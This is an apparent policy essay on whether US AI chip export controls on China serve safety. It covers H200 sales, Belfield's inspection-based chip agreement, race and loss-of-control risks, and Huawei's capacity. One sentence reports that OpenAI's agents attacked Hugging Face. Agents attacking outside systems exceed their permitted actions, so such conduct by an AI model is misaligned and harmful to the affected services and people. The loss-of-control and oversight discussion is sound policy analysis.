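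The payment attached to the H200 is even harder to explain as a safety measure, because giving the US Treasury 25% does not make a shipment that would help a careless laboratory any less dangerous. In CSIS's *Export Controls*, the trade lawyer Thomas Howell lists revenue, industrial policy and bargaining in trade talks among the uses that officials have made of the controls beyond national security. He objects to proposals to go further and steer Nvidia's production towards American buyers. He also denies that H200s for China take capacity from Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, because the two use different factory processes, packaging and memory. His claim conflicts with the Institute for Progress's warning about displaced chips, at least for the Vera Rubin generation.

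Trading chips for concessions isn't necessarily bad for safety. Washington could use the leverage the controls gave it to offer H200s in return for independent tests of Chinese models. But its known conditions for selling the chips have been money and limits on who gets them.

The cap on volume is more ambiguous. The Bureau said the conditions are meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding "the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". If officials wanted to prevent dangerous training runs, they would presumably base the ceiling on how much compute such a run takes, but they set it as a share of American sales. A supporter can answer that Amodei's argument supports using a ratio, because a lead is measured relative to the other country. In Amodei's view, chip controls provide time, and other measures have to make developers use it well. That is a fair defence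 of the design, but a supporter who makes it concedes that chip controls are only part of a safety policy.

### What a control built for safety would look like

The Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketched a chip control with built-in safety. He took the idea from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and get help with civilian nuclear power.

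His scheme starts with domestic regulation. A company planning a very large training run would have to notify its government first, protect its weights from theft and, in time, submit a risk assessment, perhaps a safety case like those required of nuclear plant operators. Auditors would check large data centres, possibly by sending cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips, since a chip that responds late may be busy with an unreported training run. Later, regulators could block the release of models that did badly in independent tests. Governments could enforce these rules by preventing developers that refuse oversight from building up large stocks of chips.

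An international agency would then certify that each country runs such a system properly. Under what Belfield calls a Secure Chips Agreement, a country without a certificate could not import advanced chips. To enforce this, he proposes a registry that gives every such chip a unique identity, followed by random audits and security features in the chips themselves. He thinks this is practical because many steps in making an AI chip have only one to three manufacturers, compared with between 6 and 59 for each of the goods that nuclear suppliers jointly control.

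Belfield notes that regulators have largely settled on 10^26 operations as the amount of training that calls for extra scrutiny. The Institute for Progress thought the cap might allow a million H200s into China in 2026. A tenth of those, running at a third of their peak speed, could do that much training in about five weeks. A Chinese company could meet every condition in the January rule, train a model of that size, and never have to show anyone whether the model could help make a biological weapon. Under Belfield's agreement, the company could get the chips only if China required such checks. If China did, the company could buy better chips than the H200, while an American company that refused oversight could not.

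Would people who defend the current controls on safety grounds sell Nvidia's best chips to China if inspectors confirmed that its developers were taking every reasonable precaution? Some would say no, and their concern for safety could still be sincere. Scott Alexander, for example, doesn't want dictators to have superintelligence, however carefully their engineers build it. No test protects people from a government that owns the model and appoints the testers, so withholding chips from a government one doesn't trust can guard against grave misuse even if the rules never mention safeguards. But refusing to sell to a careful China is much harder to justify for someone who mainly fears losing control of AI.

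Belfield's plan has problems too. China would have to want foreign chips badly enough to let inspectors in, and that incentive shrinks as its own chips improve. He expects the institutions to take years or decades to build. The plan isn't neutral between countries either, because he also explores a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train the most advanced models together, leaving agreements with adversaries to the last stage.

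He also presents the agreement as building on the existing export controls, so a safety advocate could defend those controls as a first step toward something better. If Washington allows the chip sales now, it will have less to offer in exchange for inspections later. That seems to me the best answer to the argument from design, but it only works if somebody in government intends to make the offer.

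### If superintelligence is not near

Brookings opposes strict controls without discussing safety. It argues that controls shut American suppliers out of the top end of the world's largest chip market and let Chinese chips take their place, so a government has to weigh that loss against the particular advantage it wants to protect. Brookings cites James Lewis of CSIS, who has documented well-meant export controls that backfired.

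Brookings argues that the value of the advantage depends on how close superintelligence is. It takes this from a January 2026 Foreign Affairs article in which Sullivan and Tal Feldman asked whether AI would accelerate towards superintelligence or "plateau for an extended period". If superintelligence is achievable, they argued, rivals would find it hard to copy quickly, and the United States should tighten controls at every layer of the chip supply chain. Brookings accepts the reasoning for that case. A blockade might be justified if a delay of a few years let American companies get there first and their advantage were permanent.

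But Brookings thought in February 2026 that the evidence pointed the other way. Scaling seemed to have "hit a wall", with modest gains on some benchmarks and no dramatic breakthroughs, and progress was coming from useful applications such as coding tools. Leading models were becoming hard to tell apart. Chinese companies were keeping up despite the controls, and one, Zhipu, had built a model with similar coding abilities using only Chinese chips. Brookings concluded that, without superintelligence to justify the strictest controls, Trump's looser policy was probably right.

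Later measurements count heavily against the plateau Brookings described. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmark results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 150 in August 2025, with OpenAI's GPT-5, to 167 in September 2026, with GPT-6 Astra. That is about 16 points a year, over a period that includes the Brookings article. Epoch estimated in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, using data up to December 2025, that the index had risen about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice the earlier rate.

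This removes the main reason Brookings gave for thinking superintelligence is far off, though it doesn't show that superintelligence is near, because nobody knows what score would correspond to it. By Brookings's own reasoning, the case for loosening the controls is now weaker than it was in February 2026.

The choice between imminent superintelligence and a plateau also omits some risks. A model far short of superintelligence might still show an amateur how to make a pathogen, which was the Bureau's worry in the diffusion rule. Chips sold during a lull in AI progress would also still work when the lull ends. An opponent of the controls who fears catastrophe but expects it to be decades away can reasonably say that selling H200s today does little harm, though she has to be fairly confident in that timeline. Belfield says that his own proposals would be much less compelling if progress did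 plateau and more compute stopped producing better models.

### When a policy does something its makers did not intend

In 1974 the United States adopted a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour to save oil. Road deaths fell sharply that year, partly because people drove less and partly because they drove more slowly. A driver who opposed the limit could not have rebutted the safety argument for it by pointing out that Congress adopted it to save oil.

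Supporters of the chip controls can say the same. If keeping chips from China lowers the chance of catastrophe, it does so whatever the Bureau wrote in 2022. The Bureau justified its proposal for reports on red-team tests by the needs of national defence, because officials wanted to know whether models were reliable enough for the companies that supply the armed forces. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons still bear on safety.

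How much the government's purpose matters therefore depends on what the charge means. If it means that chip controls are part of AI safety by definition, the purpose is a decisive objection, at least for the rules on China, because a measure that officials adopted to preserve a military and commercial lead isn't automatically a safety measure. The diffusion rule is a partial exception, since the Bureau also cited misuse by non-experts. But someone could share that concern and still think that rationing chips for most of the world was a poor way to address it.

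If the charge is that opponents of the controls don't care about safety, it is weaker if the controls are meant to serve American advantage. Someone who reads the rules and speeches and concludes that they are about rivalry with China has an honest reason to oppose them, one that reveals nothing about how much she cares about catastrophe. But this doesn't clear every opponent. A chip executive might privately believe that a sale will help a reckless laboratory build something dangerous, yet say in public that the controls were only ever protectionism. Even if he is right about the controls, his critics would be right that he is disregarding the danger.

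None of this refutes the claim about the controls' effects, because the motives of the people who wrote the rules don't settle how the chips would be used in China or what American developers would do with a longer lead. An opponent who wants to rebut the claim has to address both questions.

The motives behind the controls can, however, help predict whether they will last and whether they will serve safety. Congress adopted the national speed limit to save oil, let states raise it on rural interstates in 1987, and abolished it in 1995, when oil was cheap again, even though lives were still at stake. A chip control kept for the sake of advantage is similarly fragile, and the H200 decision shows how quickly it can give way once a president decides that sales serve America better. Officials who value the lead for its own sake also have little reason to use any of it for caution, and Trump has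 said that he will not slow AI development. So a supporter who wants the controls to give time for safety work must also persuade a government that adopted them for other reasons to regulate American developers.

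## The case that the controls make a dangerous race with China more likely

If Washington restricts chips mainly to stay ahead of China, officials in Beijing can see that motive. Some people who fear an AI catastrophe think this is the worst thing about the controls. They expect a China that feels under siege to treat AI as a contest it must win, and they expect two governments in such a contest to take risks that neither would take alone.

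Anyone who opposes the controls because she thinks they make a dangerous race with China more likely is a counterexample to the claim that opponents don't care about AI safety. She could be wrong about what the controls do, but it makes little sense to say that she doesn't care about catastrophe when she opposes the controls in order to prevent one.

### People who fear the race more than the rival

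Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see three dangers in a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence. The United States might lose. The race might start a war, because a government that expects to fall permanently behind has a reason to strike first, and because a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which Beijing claims. And the winner might build a system nobody can control, a danger they think could be far worse than either of the other two.

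Racing makes loss of control more likely because AI is quicker to build without care, so developers in a hurry spend less time and money on alignment. The least cautious developer can determine the outcome for everyone. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". An official who thinks about AI that way might accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control rather than come second.

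Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is in this race. They see none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and Beijing doesn't talk or act in public as though it meant to reach superintelligence first. They quote the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of a racing China "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They also cite the journalist Garrison Lovely, who made the same complaint in the title of a 2024 post, *China Hawks Are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. That year a commission that advises Congress on China had recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI as capable as people. Rendall and colleagues think that some who promote the story believe it and that others may be exaggerating the threat. They say much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry.

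These points don't by themselves justify selling chips, and Rendall and colleagues don't ask Washington to lift the controls. They mention the H200 decision only as a sign that the United States hasn't consistently been racing. But they therefore treat strict chip controls as part of racing, and a reader who agrees with them about the danger could easily oppose the controls. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, shares their concern about the danger and has long criticized the controls. Rendall and colleagues cite his 2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* on the risk of war over Taiwan and on the need to include Chinese experts in international forums on AI safety.

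Rendall and colleagues also want governments to share solutions to the alignment problem with their rivals. They cite the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They also discuss an international agency to regulate superintelligence. Someone who backs measures like these while opposing chip controls plainly cares about AI safety.

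People can make this argument without fearing a race, though. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how companies and politicians use the race with China as a reason to drop safety rules. OpenAI, for instance, told the US government in 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri argues that such talk also reduces international agreements to "toothless declarations of principle". If talk of a race is dangerous, that applies to arguments against safety laws as well as arguments for chip controls. So an executive who warns that the controls make the race more dangerous, then tells Congress that safety rules would make the US lose it, has a consistency problem much like the one Scott Alexander found on the other side.

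### From a chip rule to a race

The argument depends on a series of steps. First, the controls convince Beijing that Washington is hostile. Beijing then treats AI as a security contest, the two countries' industries become less connected, each government hides more of what it is doing, and an agreement on limits becomes harder to reach. International relations scholars call the general pattern a security dilemma, in which one country acts to protect itself, another feels less safe and responds, and both end up worse off.

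There is plenty of evidence that Beijing resents the controls. The day after the Bureau filed its remote-access rule in November 2026, a foreign ministry spokesman called it economic coercion (Global Times, *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*). The commerce ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and said China would take countermeasures to protect its "sovereignty, security and development interests" if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

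These objections show resentment more clearly than fear, and ministries object to tariffs in much the same words. Some Chinese analysts also traced the rule to quarrels inside Washington. Chen Hong of East China Normal University told the newspaper that the Commerce Department had issued it hastily, under pressure from Congress and rival departments. He still called American policy containment, but a rule that looks like the result of a bureaucratic fight is weaker evidence of America's long-term intentions than one that looks planned.

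Chinese reactions to Amodei's September essay are more informative, because there the controls got in the way of a safety proposal. Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) reports that he called for a slowdown and an end to chip sales, and asked Washington to withhold chipmaking equipment and crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. China's foreign ministry dismissed his warning as fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* describes an editorial in the state-backed *Global Times* that called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said that shutting China out would raise the risk of losing control of AI. The commentator Xiang Ligang, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *China slams Anthropic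 CEO's call to slow AI as 'hostile' & 'groundless'*, identified the proposal's weak point when he said that Amodei admits a slowdown would need China's cooperation and yet wants to restrict its chips and widen the American lead.

Beijing probably wouldn't have welcomed the essay even without the chip demands. *China Daily*, another state newspaper, also attributed the essay to American companies' fear of competition and their wish to keep investors interested, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. These are government outlets with an interest in ending the controls, so their complaints are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe. Still, the chip demands gave them an easy reason to tell readers that the talk of safety was a cover. But *China Daily* supported the safety talks that the two governments were planning,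 and it said that treating AI as a zero-sum race makes cooperation on the risks harder.

There is much less evidence that the controls have made Beijing see AI as a security contest. The Chinese government had already published a plan in 2017, five years before the chip controls, to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. And the people who make this argument often say that China isn't racing for superintelligence. If they are right, four years of controls, which Washington has tightened several times, have not yet provoked that race.

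Rendall and colleagues reply, in effect, that it is still early. They warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story takes hold. They also expect that most policymakers currently regard superintelligence as science fiction, but that could change quickly as the systems improve. Supporters of the controls can argue instead that China isn't racing because it lacks the chips, which would mean the controls are working. Both explanations fit what is publicly known, so the fact that China doesn't seem to be racing can't settle the dispute.

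Separating the two chip industries is close to being the purpose of the controls, and China has added to the separation by restricting purchases of the H200. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that Chinese orders for the H200 were few because China was trying to build its own chips. Safety advocates have a particular reason to regret this, because Haydn Belfield's chip registry relies on a few manufacturers that inspectors can reach, and chips that Chinese companies design and make at home would fall outside it unless Beijing agreed to include them.

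The models haven't separated in the same way. Chinese developers still publish the weights of many of their models, and *Global Times* claims that people have downloaded Chinese open models more than 10 billion times. Tom's Hardware says that many users have moved to cheaper Chinese models. American researchers can study the internals of the open Chinese models, which outsiders can't do with most of the leading American ones.

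So there is little sign yet of the secrecy that the argument predicts. Secrecy would matter a great deal because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could easily disagree about which is stronger and go to war each believing it would win. The case against the controls would be much stronger if, for example, Beijing told its developers to stop publishing their best models after a new round of American restrictions.

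### Negotiating while the controls were in force

Whether the controls make agreement harder is easier to check, because the two governments have talked about AI several times since the controls began.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and the Chinese side used the meeting to complain about American restrictions. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. About two weeks later, the United States tightened its controls on chipmaking equipment and memory. China responded by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers need, but it didn't disown the nuclear agreement.

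The U.S. and China resumed AI talks in September 2026, eight months after Washington opened the way for H200 sales. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls the meeting the two countries' first AI dialogue, overlooking the earlier talks in Geneva, and notes that President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time. A few days later, Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Both events weigh against the claim that controls close off talks, although the looser H200 policy may have helped.

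The Bureau filed the remote-access rule on Monday 16 November, three days before Trump was to meet Xi in Shenzhen, and China threatened countermeasures the next day. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggested that the dispute over hardware might now affect the coming talks on AI safety. On Wednesday Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other leader since taking office in 2013, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

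The meeting produced some friendly statements about AI and very little detail. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but neither side announced a major breakthrough. Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Trump told reporters on the Friday that he and Xi would do "joint guardrails", but he didn't say what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

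The understanding on military AI does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that a week later neither government had explained how it would work or how anyone would check compliance. It also limits only military uses of AI, so a company could train a model that nobody can control without violating it.

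In Shenzhen, Trump also told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, while Xi said that AI should always remain under human control. That difference may affect the chances of an agreement more than any chip rule does. A government can block limits on AI simply because it doesn't want them, and in autumn 2026 most public objections to international rules came from Washington.

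The warmth may also have been tactical. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that "Trump is Xi's best option", because officials in Beijing blame divisions within the administration for the latest curbs and see the president as their best chance of stopping more. Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a consultancy, told CNA that the chance of talks on AI safety had probably fallen. She blamed the scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China, over which Jensen Huang had lost his job as chief executive that month. Chinese officials could see an internal fight in Washington, she said, and "don't really know who they can talk to".

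China has mostly retaliated against chip rules through trade. In September 2025 the United States extended its restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and a month later China introduced sweeping controls on rare earths, a group of metals that many industries need. Such retaliation is costly and could escalate, but safety-minded opponents of the chip rules are more afraid that China will hurry its AI developers or walk away from talks about risk. It could still walk away. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because the United States had sold weapons to Taiwan, so it is willing to use safety talks to protest about something else.

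### Chips as a bargaining counter

Supporters can argue that the controls make an agreement with China easier to reach, because China will accept limits only if it gains something in return, and it wants chips.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a related argument in 2024. Like Amodei, he wanted the United States to have a lead that it could partly use for safety. He thought Washington could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumed China would not attack before the United States gained that position, and that Washington could then either intimidate Beijing into accepting the regime or overthrow its government with tolerable losses. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence might help a dictator at home. The plan also depends on a government that wants a safety regime, and they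 say the Trump administration has sought dominance and shown little concern for alignment.

Supporters sometimes conflate two ways the controls might strengthen a negotiator. The controls could pressure China into wanting a deal by making it fear falling further behind, or they could give Washington something to trade, such as better chips in return for inspections. Belfield's scheme is a trade, so it requires Washington to be willing to sell. Amodei's plan to hold talks while keeping the controls in place leaves only pressure, the kind that creates a security dilemma. If the controls turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, as he hopes, they will also give Beijing its strongest reason to be afraid.

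Critics of the controls reply that leverage helps safety only if someone intends to use it for that purpose. Washington does bargain with its chip rules. After the two governments exchanged restrictions in 2025, they shelved the American rule on subsidiaries and the Chinese rare-earth controls together as part of a trade truce. Before the Shenzhen meeting, according to CNA, Trump put off tougher limits on chips, and when reporters asked about divisions over how hard to press Beijing he said, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there." Washington got trade concessions and a cordial summit, and had earlier got money for the H200s, but it got no known promise about how Chinese developers test their models.

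The Shenzhen meeting followed the same pattern. Trump didn't mention chips in his opening remarks to Xi, and they don't appear in the Chinese account of the talks. Bessent insisted that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". In an interview that week, Trump suggested that the United States might let China buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced, and he didn't attach a safety condition. If he had wanted to trade chips for inspections, he would presumably have saved that offer for the negotiations.

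A supporter of the controls can answer that the United States can save its leverage for later. A future president might want an agreement, and chips already in Chinese data centres can't be offered again. "Joint guardrails" would also give the administration a chance to link the two subjects if it chose to. This is a reasonable case for not selling now as long as China still wants American computing power, and its strong protest over remote access suggests that it does.

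Democrats, who won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, don't seem to want to trade the controls away either. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told The Straits Times that they were signalling a strong push to enforce or reinstate strict controls on high-end chips. If Congress keeps the controls for their own sake, negotiators can't offer to relax them in exchange for a deal.

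China may also need less persuading than the leverage argument assumes. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state has an interest in its rival losing control of superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about alignment. If they are right, Beijing might agree to some precautions without getting chips in return. That weakens both the argument that the controls are needed for a deal and the argument that they prevent one.

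### How much of the hostility comes from the chips

Opponents who fear a race have to show that the controls make things worse than the rest of the rivalry would have anyway, which is difficult because so much else is happening at the same time. In November 2026, while the two governments were arguing over remote access, a tariff truce was due to expire on 10 January, China's suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports was about to run out, and American lawmakers were close to a deal to ban Chinese cars. If relations sour in early 2027, chips will be only one of several possible causes. Taiwan, which divided the two countries long before anyone worried about AI, will be another.

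As a rough test, if the controls drove the hostility, it should ease when Washington loosens them and grow when it tightens them. Washington loosened them in January 2026, and eight months later the two governments held talks on AI. But those talks also followed a summer in which OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which might have alarmed both governments whatever chips China could buy. Beijing also responded to the loosening by restricting some H200 purchases, which suggests it didn't welcome the change. Washington then tightened the controls in November, and Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called the presidents' meeting three days later the "friendliest, most positive" of the year. He added that China should have no "excessive illusions" about what summits can change.

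Over a few months, then, diplomacy doesn't seem to have followed the controls closely in either direction. But these are only a few cases of how leaders behaved at summits. We can't learn from them what Chinese officials decided in private about how hard to push their AI developers, or whether those developers test their models less because they feel behind. Those effects matter most for safety. In formal models of such races, enmity between the competitors is a danger in its own right, alongside how close the race is, but nobody has measured how much enmity the chip controls have added.

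Direct retaliation is the one effect that observers can trace to the controls with some confidence, because Beijing says what it is retaliating against. This also lets them compare one control with another. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that the MATCH Act, the bill aimed at chipmaking equipment, would probably be "a pretty big red line for China". A limit on how many H200s an American company may sell is unlikely to provoke a comparable response, since Beijing is itself restricting purchases. Someone who fears a race therefore has a stronger reason to oppose new restrictions on China's chip factories than to demand that Nvidia sell more H200s, and a fear of provoking China does not by itself justify everything Nvidia has lobbied for.

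## Whether selling chips to China slows its own chip industry

Jensen Huang's main argument for selling chips to China is that refusing to sell helps Chinese chipmakers, not that it might provoke Beijing. He made this case to several House committees in a closed hearing on 1 December 2026, soon after Nvidia had reinstated him as chief executive. In his opening statement, printed in full in CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*, he says that restricting American suppliers can give companies such as Huawei "a protected home market to build scale". He says those companies can then develop standards that compete with American ones and extend Chinese influence abroad. He compares this with 5G, the mobile technology in which Huawei became one of the main suppliers.

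Huang argued on an earnings call in 2025 that letting American companies sell to China would make the country dependent on American technology, while bans would force Chinese rivals to innovate, according to The Korea Times.

The reasoning is that sales help a chipmaker cover its costs and improve its products. More sales spread the high cost of designing an advanced chip, factories waste fewer chips as they gain experience, and software improves as more engineers use it and report its faults. Much of Nvidia's appeal comes from CUDA, the software for which developers have written most AI code. If Alibaba can buy Nvidia chips, its engineers have little reason to rewrite their code for CANN, Huawei's alternative. Without Nvidia chips, they would have to, and Huawei would get Alibaba's money and the engineers' bug reports.

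In his statement, Huang treats this as a matter of winning the AI race, but someone who fears a catastrophe can make the same argument. For example, Haydn Belfield's plan to trade chips for inspections works only while China needs foreign chips. If the controls lead China to do without them, one of the few tools that could hold its developers to a limit will be gone, perhaps before anyone has agreed what the limit should be.

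China's dependence on American chips gives Washington some leverage. The chips China has already bought would keep working if sales stopped, but they would soon be too few. If the largest training runs keep growing 4.2-fold a year, a stock just large enough for a leading run today will be less than a quarter of what one needs a year from now. A bigger problem for this leverage is that Washington's reversals over the H20 in 2025 gave Chinese customers a reason to look for another supplier even while Nvidia is selling.

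Dario Amodei doesn't think selling chips to China can slow its chip industry. In January 2026 he wrote that the Chinese were "determined to develop their native chip industry one way or another". He expects that to take them many years, and thinks selling them chips only gives them a boost in the meantime. Sales give China more compute now whether Huang or Amodei is right, but they slow its chip industry only if Huang is right.

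### How many chips Huawei makes, and how good they are

Huawei designs the Ascend line of AI chips, and SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer, makes them. Outsiders have to piece together production numbers from plans, leaks and estimates that differ greatly.

| Reported | Figure | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025 | US government estimate |
| Autumn 2025 | 600,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies for the whole line | Huawei's plans, from unnamed sources |
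| December 2025 | "A few million" 910Cs in 2026 | US officials, from an unnamed source |
| After April 2026 | About 750,000 of the newer 950PR in 2026 | Huawei's reported target |
| September 2026 | More than 1,000 "super-nodes" of 910Cs deployed so far | Huawei |

Both the American estimates and Huawei's plans for 600,000 chips come from Bloomberg's reporting, the first as quoted in Brussels Report (2026), an opinion article, and the second as relayed in MEXC News' *Huawei’s aggressive AI chip target threatens Nvidia’s market dominance*. Each 910C combines two dies, the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits. The 1.6 million dies, which included those already in stock, would therefore have made 800,000 chips only if every die worked and Huawei made nothing else. The officials who expected a few million chips were assuming several times what Huawei planned, and according to Bloomberg's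 source, their estimate added urgency to the decision to allow H200 sales.

The best public check on 2026 so far is the count of super-nodes, large systems that link many chips, in City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). If each is a CloudMatrix 384, Huawei's standard 910C system of 384 chips, a thousand contain 384,000 chips. This total leaves out chips in smaller systems and the newer 950 series, but it also covers more than one year. It looks much closer to Huawei's plan than to the officials' estimate.

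Officials in Washington also concluded that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 performs as well as Nvidia's NVL72, which contains 72 Blackwell chips. Huawei's system needs more than five chips to match each of Nvidia's. On this comparison, a thousand of Huawei's systems equal about 72,000 Blackwells, or roughly 1% of what the Institute for Progress expected American companies to produce in 2026. In Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*, Eric Xu, Huawei's chairman at the time, claims that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China but admits that its individual chips are less powerful than Nvidia's.

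Huawei is short of manufacturing capacity rather than customers. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, based on existing orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others. SMIC makes Huawei's 950PR chip without the most advanced lithography machines, and gets far fewer working chips from each silicon wafer than TSMC does. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that by September Huawei had raised the price of another model, the 950DT, by 60%, blaming a shortage of components. American controls have also cut Huawei off from the newest memory made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, so it now designs its own.

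This shortage weakens Huang's argument in the short run, because a company that already sells every chip it can make can't sell more when the US bans a competitor. It can charge more, though. When Chinese buyers pay 60% extra for the same chip because they can't get enough of anything better, Huawei has more to spend on its next design. The evidence supports this part of Huang's argument best.

The shortage is also relevant to his fear of Huawei's influence abroad. Xu said Huawei has no plans to export AI chips on a large scale because demand at home exceeds its supply, although The Straits Times reports that the company is exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt. If Chinese companies could buy all the Nvidia chips they wanted, Huawei might have more chips left to export.

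### What Beijing did when Washington offered the H200

China's dependence on American chips is up to Beijing as well as Washington, and Beijing was already pushing buyers toward domestic chips before the January 2026 rule eased US limits. In August 2025 it asked publicly owned computing centres to get more than half of their chips from Chinese producers. After Trump announced the H200 decision that December, Chinese officials held emergency meetings about whether to let the chips in. Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025), a Reuters report, describes a proposal to make companies buy a set ratio of domestic chips with every H200.

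Those officials were worried that access to better foreign chips would slow China's own industry, as Huang says it would. Their worry is real support for his argument, since they know their own industry well and had no reason to favor his view in private meetings. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, some American officials also seem to have concluded that selling the H200 while holding back newer chips could slow China's push for independence.

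But Beijing acted on the worry by keeping most of the chips out. In January 2026, Chinese customs officials told import agents that the H200 was "not permitted", and the government told technology companies to stop ordering it, according to CSIS. The government later let in a limited number. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites a July report by The Information that approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, which companies could use for training. Beijing wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference, which means running finished models.

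By the autumn, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Based on the Institute for Progress's estimate of Chinese output, the stockpile held more than twice the computing power that China's own chipmakers could add in 2026.

Nvidia's accounts are consistent with this. It sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. That figure covers all licensed Hopper products and isn't broken down to show H200 sales (Financial Express, 2026). In December 2025, Nvidia had reportedly set a price of about $27,000 per H200 for Chinese customers (ServerNews, *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*). At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 90,000 chips, a small fraction of the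 number in Hong Kong. In November, Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments.

Still, $2.4 billion is a lot of business for Nvidia, whose chief executive had said its share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero. Huawei's revenue target works out at about $3 billion a quarter. Chinese companies plainly want Nvidia's products. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia card that the export rules allow. Their combined list price was above $35 billion, nearly three times what Huawei expected to earn from AI chips in all of 2026.

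So Chinese companies behave much as Huang predicts, while their government behaves as Amodei predicts. Beijing admits H200s for training, where Huawei is weakest, but reserves inference for Chinese chips, which protects Huawei's sales where it can already compete. The H200s that get in add to China's compute while taking few customers from Huawei.

A defender of Huang can reply that Washington created this determination, but China's drive for self-sufficiency is older than the chip controls. China set up a national fund to invest in chipmaking in 2014, and Huawei began selling the first Ascend 910 in 2019, the year Washington put the company on a trade blacklist and three years before the chip controls. The controls may still have strengthened the drive. Paul Triolo, whom Brussels Report quotes, says they pushed Huawei into a close relationship with the Chinese government that its founder,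 Ren Zhengfei, had always resisted. Thomas Howell, writing for CSIS, says they induced China to speed up its drive for self-sufficiency, though he doesn't measure by how much.

The controls seem to have changed which chips Chinese companies buy. Before 2022, Alibaba and Tencent had strong reasons to prefer Nvidia, regardless of Beijing's plans, and now they are among Huawei's largest buyers. If the controls caused this shift, Huang's argument for selling to China was stronger in 2022, when unrestricted sales might have kept those companies from working seriously with Huawei. It is weaker now because they have done much of the work of switching and Beijing can make them continue.

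### Which chips Chinese developers train on

The companies that build China's best models have not switched completely to Chinese chips. DeepSeek worked with Huawei's engineers to make its V4 models run well on Huawei's Ascend chips before releasing them in April 2026, and it didn't give Nvidia or AMD the same early access. It also plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models. But a study suggests that DeepSeek used Nvidia's export-controlled Blackwell chips to create V4.

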